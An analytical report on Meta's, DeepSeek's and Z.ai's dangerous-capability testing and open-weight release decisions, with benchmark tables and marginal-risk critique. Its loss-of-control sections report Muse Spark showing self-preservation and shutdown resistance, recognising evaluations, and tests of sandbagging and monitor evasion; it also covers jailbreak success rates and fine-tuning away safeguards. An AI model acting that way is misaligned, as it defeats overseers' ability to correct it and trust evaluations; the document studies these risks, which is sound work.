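In July 2024, NTIA (2024), the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. Meta had urged the agency to use marginal-risk analysis, comparing open models with closed models and with older technologies. NTIA adopted this approach and added another comparison. To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater than the risk from:

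- similar models with closed weights
- other technologies, such as search engines, and less capable AI models
- open-weight models already in circulation.

Safeguards complicate the comparison with closed models because they block some requests, so an attacker may be unable to use everything a closed model can do. If a closed model could help with an attack but refuses nine times out of ten, an equally capable open-weight model without working refusals adds a good deal of risk. But Kapoor and colleagues also point out that analysts shouldn't assume a closed model is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

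The comparison with existing open-weight models avoids this problem, since an attacker can strip the safeguards from any of them. It is also the most convenient comparison for a developer, because the baseline rises every time another company publishes a stronger model. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The agency also noted that most research on what these models can do uses models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model might appear only after its release. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that measuring marginal risk would be "extremely difficult" even if researchers could predict a model's performance perfectly. But if marginal risk is what matters, the developer is best placed to measure it before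 release, because it has the model before anyone else does.

### Llama 3 and its trials with people

In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters. Meta's paper on them, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes two human uplift trials.

The cyberattack trial used 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. Each volunteer first tried a hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed and found no significant improvement in either group. Practice on the first challenge could have improved results on the second, but that would have made the model look more useful, so it doesn't explain why Meta found no significant improvement. With only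 31 people in each group, however, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Meta designed the chemical and biological trial with outside specialists. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet. The remaining teams also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

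Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and chance of success. They used a Delphi process, revising their judgements over several rounds to reduce individual bias. Meta found no significant benefit from the model, either overall or when it looked separately at the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions or at chemical and biological attacks. It concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of adding to the danger from such attacks.

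The trial assessed written plans, not whether anyone could turn them into a working weapon. But it measured marginal risk unusually directly, because the control teams showed what people could do without the model. Meta ran the trial on a model it was about to release openly, so it evidently didn't think open release made such tests pointless.

Meta used the internet as its baseline rather than other open-weight models. Llama 3 405B was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time, so Meta could not have argued that attackers already had a better one.

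Meta's safeguards for Llama 3 were less suited to open release. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's paper on its cyber tests, recommends that cloud companies hosting the model install Llama Guard 3, a filter that can detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. An attacker running a private copy of the model would leave the filter out.

### What a model must "uniquely enable"

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which turned marginal risk into rules for releasing models. It covers a short list of catastrophic outcomes in cyberattack and in chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are essential parts of the path to the outcome. Its example for biology is a small group with little training that learns to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta (2025) then assigns the model to one of three levels:

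| Level | What the model does | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | stop development |
| High | gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable it | do not release |
| Moderate | gives no significant uplift | release |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose two companies release models in the same week, and either model could guide an attack that nobody could carry out before. Under a literal reading, neither model uniquely enables the attack, because an attacker could use the other one instead, even though the two releases together made the attack possible.

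The High level doesn't require uniqueness, so it would cover some of these cases. But whether a model reaches that level also depends on what other companies have released, because Meta defines uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has existing resources, including "existing AI models". If another company's model already provides the same help, the measured uplift from Meta's model is smaller.

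Meta also limits its list to outcomes that are "net new", meaning nobody can achieve them with existing tools at the same scale and cost. It says it may remove outcomes that stop meeting its criteria. Taken literally, these terms would let Meta stop testing for a catastrophe once someone else's model had made it achievable, though Meta probably didn't intend that.

Under Meta's framework, tests should suit the way the company plans to release a model. Evaluators should consider how an attacker might enhance the model's capabilities, and what tools and computing power the attacker could get. Meta set no numerical thresholds, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature for them. Senior staff decide whether an uplift is significant, so outsiders can't check a rating against a fixed standard.

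### Llama 4's missing results

Two months later, on 5 April 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4. The Future of Life Institute found that the model card mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. The card did not say how Meta ran the tests or give the model a risk level under the new framework. For cyberattacks, the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Meta listed the abilities it had examined, such as exploiting security vulnerabilities, but gave "no quantitative results".

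Meta did publish other numbers. *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct*, its card for the smaller of the two models, reports scores on more than a dozen ordinary benchmarks, 7.38 million hours of processor time and 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Meta also described its work to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests, and left developers to tailor safety to their own uses.

Release mode can't explain why Meta reported less about its testing of Llama 4 than of Llama 3, because Meta published the weights of both. Formal commitments don't explain it well either, because Meta had made more of them by the time it released Llama 4. It had signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and had just published its own framework. The Llama 4 card doesn't contain enough information to tell whether Meta tested the model as thoroughly as Llama 3 and kept the results private,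 or ran a smaller set of tests.

### The tests on Code World Model

Later in 2025, Meta released Code World Model (CWM), a model with 32 billion parameters. *CWM* (2025), the technical paper, summarises a risk assessment that Meta describes in full in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The assessment covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, and includes a first attempt to measure the model's honesty.

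Meta ran the same tests on CWM and three larger open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. It used each developer's recommended settings and allowed long answers so that the models had room to reason.

Meta tested cyberattack capability with multiple-choice questions and practical tasks. For each practical task, a model could run commands and write programs in a test environment, and had ten 15-minute attempts. The tasks were 40 public "capture the flag" challenges from the Cybench collection, ten simulated machines from the training platform Hack The Box, and 12 private challenges on exploiting compiled programs.

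The biology tests ranged from textbook knowledge to laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio, which had also tested gpt-oss, supplied several of them. For two others, Meta and outside experts started from the work needed to produce dangerous organisms and wrote questions about safer organisms with similar properties. Using safer organisms let Meta test relevant skills without writing instructions for a weapon. One of these two tests has 400 questions drawn from 60 laboratory procedures.

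The table gives the main results, in percentages unless it states otherwise.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber knowledge | 63.6 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 | – |
| Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 | – |
| Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | 41.0 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 41.9 | – |
| Compiled programs exploited, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
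| Biology knowledge | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | – |
| Chemistry knowledge | 64.6 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 | – |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33.0 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | – |
| Procedures for proxy organisms | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | – |

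Meta inferred from these results that CWM was safe to release. CWM is generally no better at dangerous tasks than the other three models, which attackers can already download. Releasing it is therefore unlikely to "meaningfully increase" the existing risk, so Meta rated it Moderate.

The scores support the comparison. On every test in the table, at least one existing model scored higher than CWM, and an attacker could use that model instead. CWM did beat some of the other models on some tests. For example, it scored higher than two of the three other models at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

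Weak testing methods also affect the comparison less than they would affect a claim that a model is harmless. Meta once concluded from low scores on CyberSecEval 2, an earlier set of tests, that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers then let a model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. But if a method understates every model's abilities by a similar amount, the ranking can still be right. Meta tried several prompts to get the best biology scores from CWM, and gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice on hacking challenges without attempting them. Both would tend to make CWM look stronger relative to gpt-oss, which makes Meta's conclusion more cautious.

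The results are less reassuring about the baseline, since all three existing models scored above human experts on the three tests with an expert score in the table. On virology troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored nearly twice as high as the experts. A developer using an absolute standard would probably investigate such results further, but in a marginal-risk assessment the other models' high scores count in favour of releasing CWM.

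Some of the developers had also not shown that those models were safe. OpenAI had published extensive tests of gpt-oss, but Alibaba had reported no comparable tests and Meta had published no results for Llama 4. In effect, Meta used Llama 4 as evidence that CWM was safe to release without having published the evidence for releasing Llama 4, although it did publish some of Llama 4's scores in the process.

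Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so both need far more memory than CWM. A somewhat weaker model could still help an attacker who can't run the stronger ones. This probably matters little for CWM because many other small models were available, but a comparison limited to larger models can't show that.

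Meta tested the models' honesty by checking whether they contradicted their own knowledge when a prompt pressured them to. CWM's final answers passed 44.8% of the time, close to Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 but far below gpt-oss at 87.3%. Meta also tested whether CWM resisted correction or sought power. It said it found nothing concerning but did not publish the results because it considered the methods too immature. These tests measured CWM's tendencies rather than its capabilities, and Meta did publish its capability results. Still, the omission shows that a developer's published results can leave out some of the safety tests it ran.

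### Why Meta left out malicious fine-tuning

Meta did not train a more dangerous version of CWM, although OpenAI had done so with gpt-oss. Meta explained that it assumed "a potential malicious user is not an expert in large language model development".

This assumption doesn't suit an open-weight model. A novice doesn't need to know how to retrain the model if one skilled person does it and uploads the result, as many people had already done with other models. The risk depends on what the most skilled person willing to share a modified model could do, which Meta's tests don't measure.

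One reasonable defence of the omission is that removing CWM's refusals would have changed its multiple-choice scores very little, because it refused only about 0.1% of the cyber questions and none of the biology or chemistry questions. This defence is weaker for the practical hacking tasks. Meta noticed that models sometimes described a solution in general terms without carrying it out, and thought safety training might be the cause.

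The other defence is that attackers can also fine-tune the existing models. If the same training improves every model equally, CWM stays behind them. But OpenAI found that malicious fine-tuning helped gpt-oss much more in biology than in cyberattacks, so the gain evidently depends on what the model has already learned. CWM specialises in code, so it might gain more or less than the others, and it is small enough to retrain relatively cheaply. Meta could have checked by giving CWM and one stronger model the same extra training. It acknowledged that a more complete cyber evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and said it planned to add this.

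The omission probably didn't change the decision on CWM, which trailed the best existing model by a wide margin on most of the biology tests. It would matter more for a model close to the best existing one, because a modest gain from fine-tuning could put it ahead.

### Where the argument stops working

A developer can't rely on marginal risk without comparing its model with others. Meta's results suggest that a developer can't safely skip the dangerous-capability tests just because its model is weaker on ordinary benchmarks. The ranking of the models changed from one test to another, so a model that is weaker overall could still be the strongest at one dangerous task. On cyber knowledge, gpt-oss came last and Llama 4 came first, but they swapped places on Cybench. Qwen3-Coder came first on procedures for proxy organisms but last at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

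Making the comparison need not take much work, since many of Meta's tests were public and all were automated, with no trials on people. Marginal risk can justify running only tests like these on a model that is clearly behind, but not publishing nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls the comparison useful but notes that most current evaluations still don't make it systematically.

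The developer of the strongest open-weight model can't use the argument, because attackers have no better open-weight model to choose. Open-weight developers compete for that position, so the most successful have the least claim to lighter testing. They could instead compare their model with closed models or the internet, as Meta did with Llama 3, but would then need to measure how much the model adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones.

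The total risk can grow even when every comparison is correct. In the earlier example, 50 attacks a year succeed with the best open-weight model. Suppose each new release adds five, which every developer considers too few to matter. After ten releases, the number has doubled to 100. Wallace and colleagues warned about this cumulative effect when they tested gpt-oss.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If developers always compared new models with those available at the start, and agreed to add no more than 20 successful attacks in total, the fifth release would exceed that limit. Its developer could fairly complain that withholding the model would prevent only five attacks, while the previous four developers had already added 20. The marginal-risk argument is persuasive because this complaint is correct about the decision to release a single model. But every developer can make the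 same complaint, so a rule for all of them has to limit the total.

Total risk doesn't have to rise, because defences can improve between releases. Kapoor and colleagues include this possibility in their fifth step. But someone then has to check that the defences have kept pace, and comparing two models doesn't show this.

Marginal risk also does little to explain how Meta's reporting changed. Meta published results from human trials for Llama 3, no results for Llama 4, and a detailed assessment for CWM. Llama 4 was the flagship, while CWM was a much smaller research model that gave Meta less reason to worry. If marginal risk had determined how much Meta reported, it should have reported more about Llama 4 than about CWM.

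Staffing may partly explain why Meta tested more. Meta's Preparedness Team wrote the CWM assessment with the company's AI security team. The assessment's core contributors include Nathaniel Li, the first-named author of the benchmark that Meta used for cyber, biology and chemistry knowledge, and Cristina Menghini, who co-wrote the honesty benchmark. The ties explanation predicts that such links to safety research would lead to more testing. But Meta may have brought in these people because it had already decided to test more.

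## Meta's closed Muse Spark and open Muse Glimmer

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first flagship model without public weights. It published the weights of a smaller related model, Muse Glimmer, in August and those of a later version of Muse Spark in October. These releases allow a comparison within one company. Meta's ties to safety researchers changed much less over those six months than, for example, Anthropic's differ from DeepSeek's. Meta tested for more dangers in Muse Spark than in Muse Glimmer, but Muse Spark was also much more capable, so the difference can't be attributed to release mode alone.

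### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

When Meta launched Muse Spark, it replaced its 2025 framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and described the changes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta commits to testing its frontier models before and after adding safeguards, and to publishing a Safety & Preparedness Report on the results. The same standards apply to frontier models "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed".

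Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) defines a model as reaching the "high risk" threshold if its capabilities could substantially contribute to any threat scenario that leads to a catastrophe. Meta can deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

The standards are the same for every release mode, but they are harder for an open-weight model to meet because Meta can't rely on refusals or monitoring to reduce the risk. A high-risk model could therefore qualify for a closed release but not an open one.

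### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April. The 158-page safety report came out the following week, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). People could therefore use the model before they could read the evidence. The current version of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April.

#### Chemistry and biology

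Meta ran two kinds of test. The first covered skills with both harmless and harmful uses, such as scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Muse Spark did about as well on these as the leading closed models. On virology troubleshooting, for example, it scored 49.7%, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.4 and 46.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The second kind covered "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that would otherwise stop an attacker. For these, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models it didn't name.

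| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B | Open-weight model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta couldn't rule out Muse Spark contributing materially to a chemical or biological attack, and rated it "high risk" before safeguards. Model A had equalled or beaten Muse Spark on two of the three tests. If Meta had reasoned as it did about Code World Model, it could have argued that releasing Muse Spark would add little to the biological danger. Instead, it rated Muse Spark on its own capabilities, even though attackers could already download a similar model.

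The safeguards included training the model to refuse, detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and monitoring suspicious users over long periods. On one set of dangerous biology requests, the deployed system refused 98.0%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Refusals were less reliable under sustained attack. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content policy in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta nevertheless judged that the safeguards together reduced the chemical and biological risk to "moderate or lower".

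Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the chemistry and biology comparison because Claude declined too many of the questions. Meta ran each test of Muse Spark 1.1, an update released in July, on up to three versions: the model without outside guardrails, the deployed system with them, and a helpful-only variant. The helpful-only variant is the closest to what an attacker could make from downloaded weights, so a closed developer that tests such a variant already has part of the evidence it would need for an open release.

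#### Cyberattack

Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk "moderate or lower", mainly because the model was well behind its competitors. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in Cybench on the first try. Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, though on only 37 of the 40 challenges. Muse Spark also failed every attempt at ten longer attack scenarios.

This rating was out of date within three months. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges, and Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" in cyber before safeguards. Meta had also begun to offer the model to outside developers through an API, which let them connect it to their own tools and write their own instructions. Meta centred its assessment on the API because it gave users the most freedom. Muse Spark 1.1 was still closed, but Meta changed its testing to suit a wider release.

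#### Loss of control

For loss of control, Meta looked at whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research beyond Meta's ability to evaluate the results, deliberately do badly on dangerous-capability tests, or evade automated monitoring. It found that the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its assigned task. Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower".

Muse Spark's result on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model acts harmfully to protect itself or its goals, looks less reassuring. Lower scores are better, and Muse Spark scored 47.7 while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta acknowledged that the model showed tendencies to preserve itself and resist shutdown, but considered them within acceptable limits. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 on the same test.

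Apollo Research, the outside tester, found that Muse Spark was more likely to recognise that it was being evaluated than any model Apollo had previously observed. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce misleading results. Meta then examined 20 evaluations and found that awareness had affected behaviour in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Meta also conceded that behavioural tests can't rule out that a model is sophisticated enough to make its whole evaluation look credible.

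Meta put Apollo's unflattering finding in the abstract of its report. A year earlier, Meta had published no results from its dangerous-capability tests of Llama 4.

### Muse Glimmer's measured and inferred ratings

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a well-equipped personal computer. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. According to Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing models, Meta released Glimmer on 10 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model and use it commercially.

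According to Meta's model card, Muse Glimmer isn't "Frontier AI" under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework therefore didn't require an assessment, but Meta's Preparedness Team made one "as a matter of prudence". Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, reproduces the card with its own copy of the weights.

| Risk area | Rating | Basis |
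|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | moderate or lower | tests of Muse Glimmer |
| Cyberattack | moderate or lower | inferred from Muse Spark 1.0 |
| Loss of control | moderate or lower | inferred from Muse Spark 1.0 |

The next table gives the chemistry and biology results as percentages. The scores for Muse Glimmer and the other open-weight models come from the card, and those for Muse Spark come from Meta's April and July reports. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 are about the same size as Muse Glimmer, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is much larger.

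| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Biology knowledge | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
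| Chemistry knowledge | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

Small score differences between documents mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 46.9% on virology troubleshooting in Meta's April report and 44.6% in its July report.

Meta argued from these results that Muse Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats", since it was about level with models of its size and weaker than larger ones that people could already download. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and the table supports it. Kimi K3 beat Muse Glimmer on all six tests. Muse Glimmer did best of the three smaller models on the tests of biology knowledge and errors in laboratory procedures, so it may still be the best choice for some tasks on a personal computer. Meta also ran its bottleneck tests on Muse Glimmer and rated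 the result "moderate or lower", but gave no scores in the card.

The inferred ratings are plausible but less well supported. Meta had placed Muse Spark 1.0 well short of the threshold, and a model weaker at hacking would be no more dangerous as a hacker. But Meta established only that Muse Glimmer was "broadly weaker", and Meta's own results show that hacking ability can change separately from general ability. Between Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1, the Cybench score rose by 27.5 points, while no score in the table above moved by much more than six. Meta could have checked Muse Glimmer's hacking ability by running Cybench on it, as it had on Code World Model.

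The inference is even weaker for loss of control, because Meta's rating of Muse Spark 1.0 depended partly on the model's tendencies, and a less capable model doesn't necessarily have better tendencies. Muse Spark 1.1 was more capable than its predecessor and did far better on Agentic Misalignment. Meta had also added monitoring for cyber misuse to Muse Spark 1.0, and a downloaded copy of Muse Glimmer lacks that monitoring.

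Meta also did not report any malicious fine-tuning in the card, although it offered the full weights for "fine-tuning and research". After Code World Model, Meta had said that it planned to add such tests to its cyber evaluations. Some people who later worked on Muse Spark knew from their own research what fine-tuning can do. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a study of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers had removed data on viruses that infect humans. The researchers restored the capability targeted by this filtering in 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one chip. Summer Yue and Nathaniel Li, the contacts for Meta's April and July reports, co-authored the study, so ignorance of the method is unlikely to explain Meta's omission.

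### Whether test results kept Muse Spark closed

The two explanations for the gap in reported testing both treat testing as an outcome. Muse Spark raises the possibility that the influence ran the other way, and that Meta kept the weights closed because of what its tests found:

testing → release mode

If so, closed models would have more published tests partly because developers had kept some models closed after tests showed they were too dangerous to release with open weights. Comparing closed with open models would then be weak evidence of how openness affects a developer's willingness to test.

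Meta's framework makes this plausible. The chemical and biological rating was "high risk" before safeguards, and two of the three main safeguards work only if Meta runs the model. Publishing the weights in April would have been hard to reconcile with the framework unless Meta had found another way to reduce the risk.

The timing suggests that test results were not the original reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was already preparing people for more closed releases in July 2025, well before the company had any results for the model. The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* quotes him as writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Worries about safety may therefore have influenced the decision before any test results did.

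Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said when Muse Spark launched that Meta had "plans to open-source future versions", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. A high-risk rating would be an odd reason to keep only the first version closed, since later versions would probably be more capable. Six months later, Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, which cites Bloomberg. That statement is compatible with a decision based on tests, but Wang was describing a general policy and, in this account, mentioned no test result.

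In the report's abstract, Meta gives the test results and the safeguards as its reasons for releasing Muse Spark inside Meta AI, its assistant. It doesn't discuss publishing the weights there, or claim that the tests decided whether the model would be open or closed.

Money is an obvious alternative explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta had spent heavily on data centres and staff, and The Decoder suggests that it had to start earning that money back. A company can charge for access to a closed model more easily than for one that anyone can host. Meta had less to protect with Llama 4, which scored 18 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Muse Spark scored 52 and ranked among the top five models.

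Test results more likely limited what Meta could open than led it to close Muse Spark. Meta probably chose how to release Muse Glimmer before testing it. It designed the model to run on people's own computers, so it must have intended to distribute the weights, and the assessment then gave it no reason to withhold them.

### The release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights

Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that on the day Muse Glimmer came out, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. About nine weeks later, on 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release under a new name. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time.

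Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. The closed Muse Spark 1.3 had beaten it on all 11 benchmarks listed on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page, including a test of long programming tasks, where Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 55.0. Meta had also just launched Muse Wonder, a more capable closed model. This fits Wang's account of the policy, in which Meta sells access to its strongest models and gives away weaker ones.

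Meta has said little about the safety of Muse Spark Open. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently. Meta also said that the model met the release criteria under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its current name for its safety policy. The article includes no risk ratings or test scores. Meta did publish risk ratings for Muse Wonder, in a model card. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and judged the risk in every area "moderate or lower" with them. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promises a full report "soon".

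Muse Spark Open needed the more detailed explanation. Three months earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and could not rule out the same rating in cyber. Version 1.2 came next, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be less capable in those areas. The extra safety training helps only as long as nobody removes it, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for retraining the model on the day of its release.

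Meta could have justified the release on marginal risk, as it did with Muse Glimmer. By August, Kimi K3 was close to Muse Spark 1.1 on most of the chemistry and biology tests in the table above, though Muse Spark 1.1 was ahead on four of the six. Kimi K3 also beat Muse Spark Open by 85 to 76.4 on one programming test, according to Meta's figures in Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). But this argument would need a direct comparison of the two models, including tests of cyberattack capability and of what each could do after malicious fine-tuning.

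The October release is also evidence that the "high risk" rating alone had not kept Muse Spark closed. Either Meta found version 1.2 less dangerous than 1.1, or it concluded that extra training or the availability of rival models had solved the problem, or the rating had never been decisive.

Competition probably affected the timing. Fortune (2026) interpreted Meta's August return to open weights as partly an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness also distinguished Meta from those companies and gave it an argument for political support against Chinese rivals, and none of these motives depends on test results.

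### What else changed at Meta

Meta's testing had already improved in 2025 with Code World Model, an open-weight release, so the move to closed release can't have started the improvement, though it may have added to it.

New staff are a more plausible explanation. In June 2025, two months after Llama 4, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to hire its chief executive, Wang. Williams describes how Zuckerberg then reorganised Meta's AI work around Wang. Scale AI carried out the study of Evo 2 with the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and two universities, so the researchers had links to established safety organisations. The Muse Spark report's author list, as reproduced by the research aggregator Pulse Augur, also includes Nathaniel Li and Cristina Menghini, who had both worked on Code World Model.

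Meta's links to safety researchers and its published testing grew at about the same time, while it was still releasing open-weight models. This is some of the best evidence for the ties explanation. But Zuckerberg hired Wang to build better models, and the safety researchers may have arrived as part of that effort.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026, after Meta had assessed Code World Model but before Muse Spark, and may have made Meta's later reports longer or more regular. In Europe, according to TechCentral.ie, the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. A developer could therefore have a legal reason to write less about a small open model such as Muse Glimmer, but not about an open model at the frontier.

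Capability is the hardest of these changes to separate from release mode, because Meta has tended to keep its strongest models closed and release the weights of weaker ones. Muse Glimmer's exemption from the framework is based on its capability, and a closed model of the same strength would presumably have qualified too. Code World Model is a partial check, since it is also open-weight and almost the same size. Meta measured Code World Model's hacking ability but only inferred Muse Glimmer's, and neither release mode nor size can explain that difference. By August 2026 Meta had a stronger model of its own to infer from, and may simply have wanted to avoid the extra testing.

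The best comparison would use one model released both closed and open. Muse Spark 1.2 comes close, because Meta offered it through its own service before publishing the weights. Capability and staff would be almost the same for both versions, so if Meta publishes separate evaluations of them, any tests it added or dropped for the open one would show how release mode affected its testing.

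## DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose published risk tests come mainly from outsiders

Meta tested Code World Model and Muse Glimmer before it published their weights. DeepSeek and, until August 2026, Z.ai published almost no such tests, so most of the public evidence about the dangers of their models comes from outsiders. Governments, a non-profit and several companies have tested the models without needing anyone's permission. This may give the two developers a reason to leave testing to others. But outsiders have mostly tested the models' cyberattack capabilities, and they published their results only after release.

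### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek reported no dangerous-capability tests for R1 or V4, although it measured V4's general abilities in detail. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's own results make V4 look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a paper about the model in *Nature*. A supplement compared R1 with other models on public safety benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model gives harmful or biased answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that people could fine-tune away an open model's protections, but it published no measurement of how much R1 could help with a weapon or a cyberattack once they had done so.

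The *Nature* paper is weak evidence that DeepSeek tests more than it publishes at release. DeepSeek may have had these results in January 2025 and kept them private, or it may have run the tests later for the journal. Either way, the results don't show that it privately tested for dangerous capabilities.

Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai has published a safety framework like OpenAI's or Meta's. The Future of Life Institute criticises both for deferring to government regulation and calls this strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity". Without a framework, outsiders can't tell what either company would do if a test found something alarming.

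### Z.ai's change with GLM-5.3

Z.ai's record is less consistent. It published a CyberGym score for GLM-5 in early 2026, but only as a measure of skill. In June it released GLM-5.2, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no benchmark results for cyberattack, safeguards, or how well the model resists hijacking.

Z.ai did much more two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find software vulnerabilities. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting them that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

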